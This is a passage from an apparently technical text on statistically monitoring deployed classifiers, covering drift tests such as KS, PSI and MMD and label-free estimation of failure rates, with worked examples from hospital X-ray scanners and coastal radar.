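The operator reduces the difference between the windows to one number, the test statistic $T$, and raises an alarm when $T$ exceeds a threshold $c$. Two batches from an unchanged stream also differ a little, because they contain different patients. The threshold therefore has to lie above most of the values that chance alone produces, and operators usually set it so that the risk of a false alarm is 5%. Software often reports a p-value instead, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the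 stream has not changed. The operator then raises an alarm when $p < 0.05$. The 5% risk applies to a single comparison, so an operator who repeats the test every day will accumulate false alarms.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that tests with known error rates should replace the occasional manual checks that clinicians now make. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

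The choice of reference window determines which changes the test can detect. Suppose B's share rises by one percentage point a month and the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a month. If the operator compares each month only with the previous one, the test will usually detect nothing, even after the share has reached 40%. A fixed reference window from the time of validation would reveal the change within the first year, but the test would also pick up harmless seasonal differences.

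### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of a single numerical feature, such as the patients' age. For every age $z$, the operator works out the share of patients aged $z$ or younger in each window, written $F_{ref}(z)$ and $F_{cur}(z)$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \max_z |F_{ref}(z) - F_{cur}(z)|.$$

If 40% of the reference patients and 55% of the current ones are 50 or younger, and the difference between the two shares is smaller at every other age cutoff, then the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic $D$ is 0.15. For two windows of $n$ inputs each, $D$ is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 0.19 with 100 patients per window and 0.086 with 500, so a $D$ of 0.15 is significant only in the larger windows.

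Most models use many features. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature triggers an alarm only if $p < 0.0025$. This keeps the overall risk below 5%, but with 500 patients per window it raises the threshold for $D$ from 0.086 to about 0.116, so the test can miss smaller changes.

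Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features relate to each other. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, drew 50,000 pairs of independent numbers and then 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2. KS tests on the two numbers gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. A larger sample would not have helped, because the distribution of each number on its own had not changed.

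### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, compares the shares of inputs that fall into each of several bins. With $p_i$ as the share of bin $i$ in the reference window and $q_i$ as its share in the current one,

$$PSI = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

In the scanner example the bins are the two scanners, and their shares go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%:

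$$PSI = (0.6-0.9)\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + (0.4-0.1)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54.$$

The index of 0.54 is more than double the usual alarm level of 0.25. The alarm would be justified here because the classifier does worse on images from scanner B. But the formula contains no error rates, so the index would also be 0.54 if the classifier had the same error rate on both scanners' images.

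The customary alarm level of 0.25 can also be too high. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the shift becomes harmful once B's share passes 21%, where the index is about 0.10. The index doesn't reach 0.25 until B supplies about 29% of the images, and by then the failure rate is 7.2%. An operator who knows the error rate for each scanner can use the tolerance to calculate a suitable alarm level instead of relying on convention.

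Small batches cause a different problem, which is false alarms from sampling noise. Even when the stream is unchanged, the average PSI is roughly $(B-1)/n$, where $B$ is the number of bins and $n$ is the size of the current window. This assumes a much larger reference window. With ten bins and 50 inputs, the average is 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no change in distribution, using ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch held 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days when it held 200. With 300 or more records, there were almost no false alarms.

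### Comparing whole embeddings

For images and text, a feature-by-feature comparison makes little sense, since a single pixel says little about a photograph. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings as a whole. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma},$$

which equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades, and researchers often base it on the median distance in the data. The statistic adds the average similarity within each window and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

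$$MMD^2 = \bar k_{ref,ref} + \bar k_{cur,cur} - 2\,\bar k_{ref,cur}.$$

Suppose that two images have a similarity of 1 if they come from the same scanner and 0 otherwise. Two random images from the reference window come from the same scanner with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The probability is 0.52 for two images from the current window and 0.58 for one image from each window. The squared MMD is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If each scanner's share of the images had stayed the same, it would be zero apart from sampling noise.

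Operators find the threshold by shuffling, because no simple formula gives it. They pool the two windows, split the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this many times. If 4 of 999 random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999) = 0.005.

Unlike separate KS tests, MMD with this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, including a changed correlation, if the windows are large enough. But it is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the window size. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used an approximation that converts each input into 200 new numbers and compares their averages, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. They ran it on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer.

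The operator can also compare the windows by training a classifier to tell them apart. The operator labels the old inputs 0 and the recent ones 1, trains the classifier on half of each window, and tests it on the other half. If the stream hasn't changed, its accuracy should be close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the scanner example, the best rule is to label images from A as old and images from B as recent. This rule is right on 90% of the old images and 40% of the recent ones, or 65% overall. With 200 test images, 65% is far above what guessing would produce. With 20 test images, it means 13 correct answers, and guessing would do at least that well 13% of the time.

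The classifier needs more data than the other tests because half of each window goes into training. But the recent images it classifies as new with the highest confidence are a natural place to start looking for the cause of the change.

### Testing outputs or explanations instead of inputs

An image has thousands of pixels, and most ways a stream of images can change are irrelevant to the model. Many operators therefore test for changes in the model's outputs instead. For a classifier with ten classes, they compare ten probabilities per image. Tests generally have more power with ten numbers than with thousands, and testing outputs avoids flagging changes that don't affect the model's answers. Guan and colleagues list simpler statistics to compare, such as average confidence or how often the model predicts each class.

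Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this difference directly. In two chest X-ray classifiers, they altered the embeddings of 2,000 images only in directions that have no effect on the output of the network's last layer. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. MMD raised an alarm in all six trials when applied to the embeddings and in none when applied to the outputs. They also tested 30 ordinary alterations of the images, such as blur, noise or rotation at three strengths each. The embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of these cases and the output test in 52%. Typically only about 13% of the movement in the embeddings, measured by squared distance, was in directions that could affect the five outputs under study.

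The embedding test is not always more sensitive than the output test. With two other networks, the researchers deliberately shifted the outputs while changing the embeddings as little as possible. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, and the embedding test detected none.

An output test can miss changes in the inputs too, since feature collapse can give X-rays with tumours the same outputs as healthy ones. Outputs can also stay the same because two changes cancel. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the features swap ranges, their sum has the same distribution as before.

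To detect such changes, Mougan and colleagues compare feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the features that produced it. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory in which the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A feature that the model doesn't use gets a share of zero, so a change in it isn't flagged. They then train a classifier to tell the attributions of old inputs from those of new ones. In the experiment with correlated numbers, KS tests on the inputs had detected no change, but KS tests on the attributions of a model trained to predict the product of the two numbers gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

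That result overstates the advantage over testing outputs. When the correlation goes from 0 to 0.2, the average product also goes from 0 to 0.2, and a test on the model's predictions would have easily detected this with 50,000 samples. Attributions do have an advantage when the two features swap ranges, but the model still captures exactly how the features determine the answer, so the alarm would flag a harmless change.

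An earlier paper, *Explanation Shift* by Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), also reports that attributions reveal concept shift, but it compares two models, one of them trained on the new labels. An operator with a single frozen model and no new labels would see the same attributions for the same inputs, even if the correct answers had changed.

### How many inputs a test needs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods of detecting shift, and later work on drift detection usually starts from that comparison. It used two standard collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and altered the test images in known ways. Some shifts added random noise, or rotated, moved and enlarged the images. Others removed images of one class, kept only that class, or made tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. Most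 shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and the tests received between 10 and 10,000 images. The researchers ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because it needs a lot of computation. The figures below are the shares of simulated shifts that each method detected.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
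| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction, detected shift best overall. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the correction to put separate tests at a larger disadvantage against MMD. The method is also convenient because anyone who runs a classifier already has its outputs. The classifier trained to detect shift performed poorly with 100 images or fewer and partly caught up when given more.

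Detection depended heavily on the kind of shift. With the best method, 20 images were enough to detect a stream that contained only zeros and some distorted images. Removing images of one class was much harder to detect. The detection rate was 7% with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. When a shift of any kind affected only a tenth of the images, the method detected 25% of cases with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. A new scanner that supplies a small part of a hospital's X-rays would resemble this last case.

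Rabanser and colleagues also found real shifts that were harmless. Using photographs of objects on a turntable, they took one half of the rotation as reference data and the other half as new data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. The tests even detected a shift between the standard training and test images of MNIST, because the sixes in the two sets have slightly different shapes. They could tell that these shifts were harmless only because they had labels for some of the new images.

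Eight years later, Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the study. For three methods, their detection rates were on average within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original rates. The ranking may still not carry over to other kinds of data, because all the shifts in the main comparison were artificial and the classifiers had only ten classes.

### Chest X-rays at the start of the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken between 2016 and 2020, with a classifier that predicted 14 findings for each image. They compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, leaving a 30-day gap between the two periods, and then moved both windows forward. For each comparison, they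 applied MMD to embeddings of the images combined with the classifier's outputs.

In March 2020, X-rays with the typical signs of COVID-19 became common, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The drift test detected the arrival of the disease and later the end of the first wave, each with some delay. The classifier's average AUC hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that measured performance is a poor guide to whether the data have drifted. It matters more to an operator whether the alarm was useful, and the stable AUC doesn't settle that. The shift may have been largely harmless for the 14 findings, but COVID-19 wasn't one of them, so the AUC could not reflect a failure to recognise it. The labels came from software that extracted findings from the radiologists' reports, and its accuracy may also have changed during the pandemic. Averages can also hide worse performance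 on some findings. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for individual findings moved more.

In their artificial shifts, detection depended heavily on the size of the windows and on the group of patients. With 4,000 images per window, replacing 5% of the current images with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm. For patients over 65, it took 30%. An increase in inpatients, who made up 57% of the patients, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients, who made up 19%, although the researchers had suspected that increases in rare groups are easier to detect. The test may therefore protect some groups better than others, and nobody has explained why.

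When the researchers increased the share of men, the p-value fell below 0.05 only after they had replaced 40% of the 4,000 images. With windows of 500 images, it never fell below 0.1. The COVID-19 comparison also used windows of 500, so the pandemic must have changed the images far more than increasing the share of men did. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a harmful shift could go undetected in that time.

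Kore and colleagues also describe a use for drift alarms in hospitals that do collect labels. Suppose radiologists check 90 images from scanner A and 10 from scanner B every month. If B's share of all incoming images rises to 40%, B still supplies only 10% of the checked images, so the expected failure rate in the check remains 3.8%, although the true rate is 9.2%. A drift alarm would prompt the hospital to change the mix of images it checks.

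### Newer comparisons of detectors

Recent studies confirm that no test is best everywhere, and that the set-up can easily decide the result. In Singh's simulation, KS tests struck the best balance between avoiding false alarms and detecting shifts. They raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, and detected up to 90% of the days on which the recorded ages had shifted. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones detected at most 46% of those days, and MMD with its default settings detected almost none.

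MMD probably failed more because of how the data was prepared than because of the method itself. One column in these census records is a sampling weight that runs to hundreds of thousands. Unless the features are on a common scale, that column dominates every distance and hides a 20-year change in age. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms in the KS tests, but the figures with and without it are identical. Uncorrected tests on 14 independent features should give a false alarm on about half of all days, so the supposedly uncorrected tests were probably corrected too.

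In the Trendyol data, the ranking was reversed. KS tests raised an alarm in every window, whether or not anything had changed, because of a handful of identifier columns. Pullu and colleagues had taken the first rows of each window instead of a random sample, so the identifiers always differed. The approximate version of MMD detected 80.4% of the windows with a strong change and raised a false alarm in 3.2% of unchanged windows, although the researchers had set its threshold partly on those same windows. It no longer worked when fewer than 0.6% of the labels had changed.

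These figures are weaker evidence about input monitoring than they seem, because the researchers left every input as it was and changed only an artificial label, which they included in the data for the tests. An operator with only the inputs would have had no change to detect. The failure of the KS tests is more instructive, since business data often contains identifiers, timestamps and counters, which will set off almost any test.

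### Significant shifts and harmful shifts

Dolin and colleagues separate two hypotheses that operators often confuse. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ as the distributions before and after deployment, $M_0$ and $M_1$ as the model's performance on them, and $\tau$ as the largest acceptable loss, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: p_0 = p_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau.$$

A shift is statistically significant when a test rejects $p_0 = p_1$, the hypothesis that the input distribution is unchanged. Evidence that the shift is harmful comes from rejecting $M_0 - M_1 \le \tau$, the hypothesis that performance has dropped by no more than $\tau$, and this normally requires new labels. Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a shift first and checking performance only after an alarm. This saves labels, but the first test may be too weak to detect a harmful shift, in which case performance isn't checked.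 A hospital that follows this order should also regularly label a few random cases.

With large windows, trivial changes become statistically significant. Suppose each window holds 100,000 X-rays and B's share goes from 10% to 10.5%. The p-value is about 0.0002, but the failure rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points. Collecting more data makes this worse, because two real streams are never exactly alike and any difference becomes detectable with a large enough sample. The size of the difference is more informative here than the p-value. The PSI for this change is 0.0003, which is too small to cause alarm.

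Small windows can miss harmful changes. When B's images make up 21% of the inputs, the failure rate rises by 2 points, which is the full tolerance. With 50 images in each window, a test on the scanner alone would detect this change about one time in three. If the operator tests 20 features and applies the Bonferroni correction, the chance drops to about one in fifteen, so the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

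Some signals track harm better than others. Badea and colleagues tried to predict how much each alteration of the X-rays would worsen the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. Predictions based on the change in average output probability had a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a baseline that assumed the average damage seen under other kinds of alteration. MMD on the embeddings did no better than the baseline. When they measured harm by AUC or F1 instead, the embeddings gave the best predictions and the output probabilities did worse than the baseline. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of failure matters before choosing a signal. Both classifiers in the study fell short of the quality that the researchers had required in advance.

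The same decision should determine the size of the windows. To detect a rise in B's share from 10% to 21% four times out of five, the operator needs about 170 images in each window, or about 320 when correcting for tests on 20 features. No formula gives the window size for embeddings, but the operator can mix old images in proportions that would just exceed the tolerance, run the test many times, and count how often it raises an alarm.

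## Estimating the failure rate without new labels

A hospital that has detected a rise in the share of images from scanner B still doesn't know what fraction of images its classifier now misclassifies. Operators can estimate that fraction from new inputs and old labels if they assume something about the missing labels, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume. To test a method, researchers take a new dataset, hide its labels, estimate the failure rate, and compare the estimate with the true rate. If the estimate is 5% and the true rate is 9%, the error is 4 percentage points. The errors quoted below are averages over many datasets.

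### Importance weighting

If the local error $e(x)$ hasn't changed, the failure rate after a shift is the old local error averaged over the new stream. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ turns this into an average over the old stream:

$$R' = \sum_x p'(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\,e(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,e(x).$$

The ratio $w(x) = p'(x)/p(x)$ is the importance weight, which measures how much more common an input is in deployment than in the reference data. With $n$ reference cases, the estimate is

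$$\hat R' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if the model was wrong on case $i$ and 0 if it was right.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled X-rays, 900 from scanner A, with 18 errors, and 100 from scanner B, with 20. When B's share of the stream rises from 10% to 40%, the weights are 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for A and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for B. The estimate is (18 × 0.67 + 20 × 4)/1,000 = 9.2%, which is the correct failure rate.

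Weighting costs precision, because a few cases now count for a lot. The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In this example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.44 + 100 × 16), or about 500, so the 1,000 labelled cases carry roughly as much information about the new stream as 500 cases drawn from it. Even that is optimistic, because most of the errors are on the heavily weighted images from B. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which is what about 260 new labels would give, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 13%.

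When images have no tag such as the scanner's name, the operator can get the weights from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from recent ones. If the two windows are equally large and the classifier gives an input a probability $s(x)$ of being recent, the weight is $s(x)/(1 - s(x))$. An image from B has an 80% chance of being recent, so its weight is again 0.8/0.2 = 4. Small errors in $s(x)$ change the weight most for inputs that are rare in the reference data. If the true probability is 98% and the classifier gives 99%, the weight is 99 instead of 49.

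No weight exists for inputs that are absent from the reference data. Suppose scanner C now supplies a tenth of the images, and A and B share the rest in the ratio 60 to 40. The hospital has no old errors from C to weight, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 8.3%, if the classifier reads all of C's images correctly, to 18.3%, if it misreads all of them.

Weights based on inputs are also wrong under label shift, where the weights should be based on labels. In the outbreak described earlier, a faint shadow appears on 50% of sick patients' X-rays and 5% of healthy patients'. If 14% of the new images show it, the share $s$ of sick patients must satisfy $0.5s + 0.05(1-s) = 0.14$, which gives 20%. The operator can then weight old sick cases by 20/2 = 10 and old healthy cases by 80/98 = 0.82. With these weights, the shadowed images add the correct 10 percentage points to the failure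 rate, whereas weights based on inputs gave 2.4. Black-box shift estimation does the same calculation with the model's answers in place of the shadow. But the operator has to know that the shift is a label shift, because a different kind of shift could cause the same rise in shadows.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers use the same sum under another name. An operational profile describes how often a program's users will give it each kind of input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space of a classifier into small cells and write the failure rate as

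$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where $Op_i$ is the share of inputs that fall in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate within the cell. With the two scanners as the cells, this again gives 9.2%. Taking the shares from the current stream and the failure rates from old labelled cases gives exactly the importance-weighted estimate.

The researchers obtain $\lambda_i$ differently. They make the cells so small that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct answer, generate random inputs in each cell, and count how often the classifier departs from that answer. They take the answer from the labelled cases in the cell, or from the classifier's own majority vote if there are none. If the labelled cases contradict each other, they count the whole cell as wrong. They compute the shares with kernel density estimation, which smooths the observed inputs into a continuous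 density.

This method gives estimates for cells with no recorded errors, but the estimates can be poor. On a set of two-dimensional points, the classifier's test error was 1.80%, while the method gave 0.49%, with a 97.5% upper confidence limit that also rounds to 0.49%. Zhao and colleagues assumed that their data represented actual use. Under that assumption, the test error and the method estimate the same quantity, so the upper limit looks far too low. The majority vote is a likely cause, because it counts a classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell as right.

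On images, by contrast, the method overestimated the failure rate. It gave 3.65% for handwritten digits (MNIST), where the test error was 2.35%, and 23.4% for photographs (CIFAR-10), where it was 8.5%. Random alterations of a photograph include many that no user would submit, so the 23.4% is probably closer to a measure of robustness than to a failure rate. The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, so for CIFAR-10 the researchers compressed the images to 16 numbers and tested only the 23,000 most common cells. At 6.7 seconds per cell, this took about 43 hours.

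### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Importance weighting assumes that the labelled cases are a fair sample of the old stream. Often they aren't, because someone's decision determines which cases get a label. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns a patient's troponin level (a sign of heart damage) only if a doctor orders the test. Statisticians call these selective labels.

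Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with selective labels and covariate shift together. Let $D$ be 1 if a reference case has a label and 0 otherwise, let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that a case like $x$ gets one, and let $L$ be the model's loss on the case, such as 1 for an error. They show that

$$R' = E_{\text{ref}}\left[\,w(x)\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot L\,\right].$$

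A case that had only a one-in-ten chance of getting a label thus also stands in for nine similar cases that didn't get one.

Suppose the hospital labelled half of A's 900 images and a tenth of B's 100, and found 9 errors among the 450 labelled images from A and 2 among the 10 from B. The raw failure rate is 11/460 = 2.4%, but the true rate in the reference period was 3.8%. With both corrections, each error on A counts as 0.67/0.5 = 1.33 errors and each error on B as 4/0.1 = 40. The estimate for the new stream is (9 × 1.33 + 2 × 40)/1,000 = 9.2%. This estimate is correct on average but very sensitive to single errors on B, since one more among the ten labelled images would have raised it to 13.2%.

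To reduce this fragility, the two statisticians add a model that predicts the loss from the features of a case. They average the predicted loss over the new inputs, then correct that average using the weighted prediction errors on the labelled cases. The estimate is biased only where the weights and the loss predictions are both wrong. The two errors multiply, so if both are off by a tenth, the bias is about a hundredth.

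They tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained a risk model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. To know the true error, they kept the real patient records but simulated the outcomes and the decisions about whom to test. The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for the different patients overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as the testing decisions depended more on the patients' features. The combined estimator's advantage in overall accuracy was smaller. A simpler method did about as well at two hospitals, and the uncertainty at the third was too large to tell which was more accurate.

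The true error was unknown for the real laboratory results, but the estimators disagreed substantially in some cases. At two of the three hospitals, for example, the combined estimate for a blood marker of heart strain was well above the estimate that corrected only for selective labels. An operator who used the lower figure might approve a model that they would reject based on the higher one.

The formula requires that recorded features explain who gets a label. If a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey, and nobody records the patient's colour, the correction fails. When Ulichney and Coston simulated such a hidden factor, every estimator they compared became biased, and the bias grew with the strength of the factor. Every estimator's bias also grew when the relation between patients and outcomes differed between hospitals.

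### Average confidence

The remaining methods mostly use the model's outputs. The simplest one averages the model's confidence and treats the shortfall from 100% as the failure rate:

$$\hat R_{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - c(x_i)\big),$$

where $c(x_i)$ is the confidence on new input $i$. If the classifier is 98% confident on A's images and 80% confident on B's, the estimate after the shift is also 9.2%. The hospital needs neither old labels nor weights for this, and it could even evaluate scanner C.

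Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that the estimate is correct on average if the model is calibrated. In their definition, a model is perfectly calibrated when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s,$$

so that of all answers given with 90% confidence, 90% are right. The definition refers to a particular stream, and for monitoring it has to hold on the new one. A classifier that reports a confidence of 96.2% for every X-ray is perfectly calibrated on the reference data, because 96.2% of its answers there are right. After the shift it still reports 96.2%, so the estimated failure rate stays at 3.8% while the true rate is 9.2%. Local error hasn't changed at all in this example. Calibration failed to carry over because the confidence didn't distinguish the two scanners.

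The proof also gives an interval for the number of failures. If the model is calibrated, failures in a batch behave like coin tosses, each with its own probability. In a batch of 500 images, 300 from A and 200 from B, the expected number of failures is 300 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.2 = 46, with a standard deviation of about 6. The interval is roughly 34 to 58 failures, or 7% to 12%. It covers only chance variation within the batch, so it can be narrow and badly wrong if the model is overconfident.

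Kivimäki and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data with binary classifiers under covariate shift. Average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. The error of the estimate often rose almost in proportion to the calibration error. This relationship is hard to use because measuring the calibration error on the new stream requires labels from it.

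### Correcting and thresholding confidence

An overconfident model's confidence scores can still be useful if they fall when its accuracy falls. The difference-of-confidences method estimates the new error rate by adding the drop in average confidence to the error rate on the reference data. If the reference error is 3.8% and average confidence has fallen from 98% to 95%, the estimate is 6.8%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), use a threshold instead. They choose it so that the share of reference cases with confidence below it equals the reference error rate. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is the estimate:

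$$\hat R_{ATC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : c(x_i) < t^*\}.$$

If the reference error is 3.8%, the threshold $t^*$ is the confidence level that 38 of 1,000 reference images fall below. If 92 of 1,000 new images fall below it, the estimated error rate is 9.2%. The images below the threshold needn't be the ones the classifier misread, since only the numbers have to match. Unlike an average, the count isn't affected by how extreme the confidence values are.

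Both corrections treat all classes alike, which can cause errors when some classes are rare. Networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common classes and underconfident about the rare ones. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident and 95% accurate when it answers "healthy", and 70% confident and 80% accurate when it answers "sick". If a tenth of its answers are "sick", its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 2.6 points. If the share of "sick" answers then rises to 40%, while the confidence and accuracy for each answer stay the same, the true failure rate is 11.0%, but the difference-of-confidences method gives 15.2%. A separate correction for each predicted class gives 11.0%.

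Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, used this idea to build MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction or threshold for each class the model predicts. They tested it across 197 shifts, using photographs of skin lesions from seven outside collections and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, from which they had removed training images to make some classes rare. Fitting each class separately reduced the error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and the average error of four methods from 6.6 to 5.8.

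The tool can also average several estimates, which reduced the error to 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. However, the researchers picked different combinations for different tasks and metrics, and an operator with no labels from the new stream might not pick as well. The two comparisons also seem to average the results differently, since ordinary thresholded confidence had an error of 4.4 points in the earlier one, lower than the 4.9 given here for the best existing method.

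Other measures of performance are harder to estimate. For precision, the share of positive answers that are right, the combined estimate was still off by 24 points, which is too inaccurate for a clinic that wants to know how many of its biopsies are unnecessary. Class-wise fitting also gives only limited protection against large changes in class frequencies. On test images from only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, it reduced the error from 27 points to 22. Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample when the shift is severe, and they acknowledge that unlabelled data can't determine performance without some assumption.

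### Agreement between models

If an operator trains a second model for the same task, every disagreement between the two means that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the question has two possible answers, both models have the same failure rate $e$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the inputs. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

$$d = 2(e - b).$$

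The rate of disagreement equals the failure rate only if $b = e/2$, meaning the models share half of their errors. On B's images, where $e$ is 20%, two models with independent errors would disagree 32% of the time. If they made all the same errors, they would never disagree, and the operator would conclude that both were perfect. Without knowing $b$, the operator can conclude only that the average failure rate of the two models is at least $d/2$.

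Training data and design largely determine how many errors two models share. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that models with the same training data, architecture and learning procedure may make the same mistakes under a shift, so some errors would not show up as disagreements. A second classifier trained on scanner A's images would probably misclassify scanner B's images in much the same way as the first.

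Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), use agreement between networks to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. They plot how often pairs of networks agree on the new data against how often they agree on the reference data. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line, and accuracy on the two datasets follows nearly the same line. An operator can therefore fit the line without labels and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the reference data. The method requires many networks and a linear relationship between accuracy on the reference data and accuracy on the new data, which doesn't hold for every shift.

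*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) includes, in a comparison on image classifiers, a method that estimates accuracy from the agreement among extra models trained for the purpose. Its errors on five classifiers average 10.1 points (the paper reports 11.3, which doesn't match its own figures). Thresholded confidence was off by 17.5 points on the same classifiers, so the extra training did help. But an error of 10 points is larger than most operators could accept, and repeating the training for each new model takes a lot of compute.

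### Optimal transport

Zang and colleagues studied radar detectors that look for ships and buoys among echoes from the sea. As the waves change, a detector can start classifying targets as clutter with high confidence. No statistic based on confidence alone reveals this failure. The researchers therefore compare the detector's outputs with the shares of the true classes in the reference data, which the detector can't influence.

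The comparison uses optimal transport, which measures the least change needed to turn one distribution into another. The researchers pair each output with a class label so that the labels occur in their reference proportions. For each pair, they measure the gap between 100% and the probability the detector gave to that label (with more than two classes, they use the largest gap for any class). The estimate is the smallest average gap that any such pairing can produce.

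Suppose a detector labels 90 of 100 echoes as clutter and 10 as targets, always with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated failure rate of 5%. But if half of the reference echoes were targets, 50 outputs have to be paired with the label "target", and only 10 outputs match it. The other 40 are "clutter" outputs, and each of these mismatched pairs adds 0.95 to the total. The remaining 60 pairs match and add 0.05 each, so the estimate is (40 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.05)/100 = 41%. If half of the new echoes are targets, the detector has missed at least 40 of them, so 41% is much closer to the true failure rate than 5%.

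Using average confidence amounts to pairing each output with the detector's own answer, which is always the label with the lowest transport cost. The transport estimate can therefore never be lower than the average-confidence estimate. In a second version, the researchers count the pairs whose transport cost is above a threshold, which they set in the same way as Garg and colleagues set one on confidence.

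The study used 71 hourly recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai, China, made over three days in November 2022. Eight detectors were each trained on one recording and tested on the other 70. To keep the many easy recordings from dominating the result, the study averaged the errors separately for low and high true failure rates and weighted the two averages equally. With two classes, average confidence was off by 32 points and thresholded confidence by 27, while the transport estimate was off by 3.8 points and its thresholded version by 2.2. With five classes, the errors of the two transport methods rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points.

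Importance weighting also failed, with an error of 32 points. This study based the weights on the share of echoes at each confidence level, so the method still relied on confidence and grouped confident but wrong echoes with reference echoes that were right. Weights based on the echoes themselves might have done better, provided the reference recording contained similar waves.

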